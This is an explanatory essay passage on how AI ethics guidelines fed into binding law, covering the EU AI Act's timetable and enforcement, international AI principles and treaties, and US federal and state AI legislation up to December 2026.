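In 2023 Parliament wanted the Act to include general principles for all AI systems, modelled on the guidelines. The final text includes them only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law without creating duties. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Recital 27* describes "seven non-binding ethical principles" that developers should apply "when possible". The expert group had called the same seven items requirements. *Recital 7*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds that the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account.

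The EU Artificial Intelligence Act also gives environmental protection less weight than the guidelines did. Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, must document energy use, but the Act has no general duty to limit it. *Article 95* leaves environmental impact to voluntary codes of conduct, along with the diversity of development teams and the wider effects of AI on vulnerable people. The expert group had listed autonomous weapons among its concerns, but the Act does not cover military AI.

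On other subjects legislators went further than the guidelines. Thomas Metzinger had wanted the guidelines to set "red lines", but companies kept that term out of the non-binding text. Five years later, the Act banned social scoring and, with exceptions, live face recognition by police in public places, which comes close to two of the red lines he had wanted.

The other large addition was a set of rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission's 2021 proposal did not include. Legislators wrote them during the negotiations, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the rules a central issue.

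### The timetable in December 2026

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended several of the Act's dates. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans, and a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
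| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure rules; enforcement of these, the bans and the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child abuse material; labelling of synthetic content by systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

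Some older systems have even longer, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) runs to December 2030.

The European Union said it postponed the high-risk rules mainly because technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise companies. Standards are a form of soft law. They are voluntary, but the law presumes that a company following an approved standard complies with the duties it covers. Without standards, each company would have had to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" data or "effective" oversight meant.

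The postponement also gives companies a reason to launch early. If a hiring program goes on the market in November 2027, its maker can generally keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, unless its design changes significantly. An applicant in 2029 could therefore be screened by a program that has never had to meet the Act's requirements on bias or oversight.

Another change made a legal duty more like a guideline again. Employers originally had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. The EU said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular.

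### The Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Quartz (2026) reported that it can also restrict a model's access to the European market. The 3 per cent limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

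The AI Office, part of the European Commission, holds these powers. It also supervises AI products whose makers developed the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. National authorities supervise most other AI products.

Companies with the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Most have signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, although Meta refused. The code's list of risks includes loss of human control. The expert group had dropped its section on AI escaping human control in 2019, so its guidelines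 contributed little to this part of EU policy.

### The international texts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. The EU helped write them, and the G20 endorsed them a month later, adding the support of China, Russia and India.

| Text | Who accepted it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | 42 governments at first; 47 adherents, including the EU, after the 2024 revision | None |
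| G20 AI Principles (2019) | The G20's members | None |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | All 193 members at the time | None, though members should report on their progress |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | Signatories include the EU, Britain and the United States | Binding on those that ratify it |

The OECD text contains five principles for AI systems and five recommendations to governments. Its 2024 revision put more emphasis on misinformation and on people's ability to override a system or shut it down safely. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* traces human oversight from the OECD text to Article 14 of the AI Act.

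The OECD's most widely adopted contribution to AI law is its definition of an AI system. It describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention use almost the same words, and laws in Colorado and California use similar ones. Courts in Paris and Denver could therefore use much the same definition of AI, even though their laws impose different duties.

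UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, reached far more countries. Its recommendation covers culture, gender and the environment in more detail than most earlier texts, and says AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance. Governments widely accused of mass surveillance still accepted it, but they had little to lose because nobody can enforce it. The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

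The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, went from guidelines to a treaty. In May 2019, its member states' ministers agreed to examine a legal framework for AI (European Audiovisual Observatory, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). The committee in charge then commissioned a survey of existing guidelines. For that survey, *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020), Ienca and Vayena reviewed 116 documents and proposed that lawmakers begin with the five most common principles, which had also been the most common in their earlier count with Anna Jobin.

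They also warned that legislators who copied the guidelines would copy their omissions, such as the little attention they paid to sustainability and solidarity. Nearly half of the documents made no explicit recommendation on human rights. The treaty that followed centres on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It binds governments but lets them decide how to apply its standards to private companies and exempt national security. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force.

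### The United States

In the United States, voluntary commitments, state laws and federal proposals compete to set the rules for AI. After reaching voluntary agreements with AI companies in 2023, the Biden administration issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. An executive order is harder to undo than a company's voluntary commitment but easier to undo than a statute, and President Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office in January 2025.

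Congress has passed laws on particular harms. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But by early December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on AI. Legislators continue to make proposals, such as Senator Mark Warner's June 2026 draft on consumer AI agents.

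States have been more active, with nearly 700 AI bills in 2024. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is the clearest step from a voluntary promise to a legal duty. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework much like the ones companies promised in Seoul in 2024. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. The governor of New York signed a similar law in December 2025. But California's law lets developers decide which risks are too high, so a company with a vague framework has less to comply with.

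A state or city law may have little effect even after it passes. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024 and postponed it the next year, before it took effect. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers, they found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but outsiders cannot tell which, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them.

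The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. His order cannot repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

### Did guidelines delay the law or prepare it?

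Critics of soft law predicted that guidelines would take the place of legislation. Ienca and Vayena partly shared this worry, warning that companies in particular might promote self-regulation to "bypass or obviate" binding rules. Europe is the best place to test the prediction because it produced guidelines and then a law on the same subject.

The guidelines explain little of the wait for the AI Act. The Commission set up its expert group in June 2018 and proposed a law in April 2021. Even if it would otherwise have started drafting at once, the guidelines delayed the law by less than three years. The delay was probably shorter, since officials would have needed time to consult and draft anyway, and the White Paper alone preceded the proposal by 14 months. Negotiating the Act then took more than three years, and the main high-risk rules will apply almost three and a half years after its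 signature. The GDPR, which had no comparable ethics guidelines before it, took over four years from proposal to adoption.

There is stronger evidence that the guidelines prepared the law. The trial of the assessment list identified subjects that existing law did not cover, and the Act's articles on oversight and disclosure retain the guidelines' ideas and some of their wording. But von der Leyen had promised legislation before the trial was over, and the Commission also wanted to prevent each country from making its own rules. The guidelines therefore influenced the Act's content more than the decision to legislate.

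The United States also had many guidelines, but they did not lead to a general federal AI law. This does not show that the guidelines prevented one, because Congress has also failed to pass a general privacy law after decades of debate. Most governments are closer to the American position than the European one. Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. A guideline can give legislators a first draft if they already intend to legislate, but otherwise it gives them something to cite when voters ask what they have done.

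### What guidelines still do

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system. It does not specify whether a recruiter with thirty seconds for each applicant is overseeing the system effectively, or how an employer could tell. Standards, official guidance and codes have to supply these details. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the AI Office is responsible for codes and guidelines as well as for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models.

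Voluntary texts now have more force than they had in 2018. Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission offers signatories a simpler way to show that they comply with Article 50, and says enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance by other means. Signing is not a complete defence, since the 2026 amendment describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". Companies help to draft these codes, so the old dispute about industry's influence is now about technical details rather than principles.

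Guidelines also cover uses that the law does not regulate. A city might use a program to score permit applications, and if that use falls outside the Act's high-risk list, the maker has no duty under the Act to test the program for bias. The 2026 amendment allows the maker to use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, for such a test under strict conditions, but does not require one. A guideline or a purchasing contract can call for the test. Military AI is a harder case because it lies outside the Act and the customer is a government. The main limits specific to military AI are military policy and whatever conditions a supplier such as Google or Anthropic is willing to insist on.

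Governments that would not join a treaty can still accept a voluntary international text. China and Russia accepted the G20 principles and UNESCO's recommendation, but neither has signed the Council of Europe's convention. Getting their agreement required general wording, and a company that wants to sell a hiring program in Brazil, Japan and France will still need a lawyer in each country. But its engineers can keep one set of records on data, testing and human oversight, because authorities increasingly ask for the same kinds of evidence even when they disagree about penalties.
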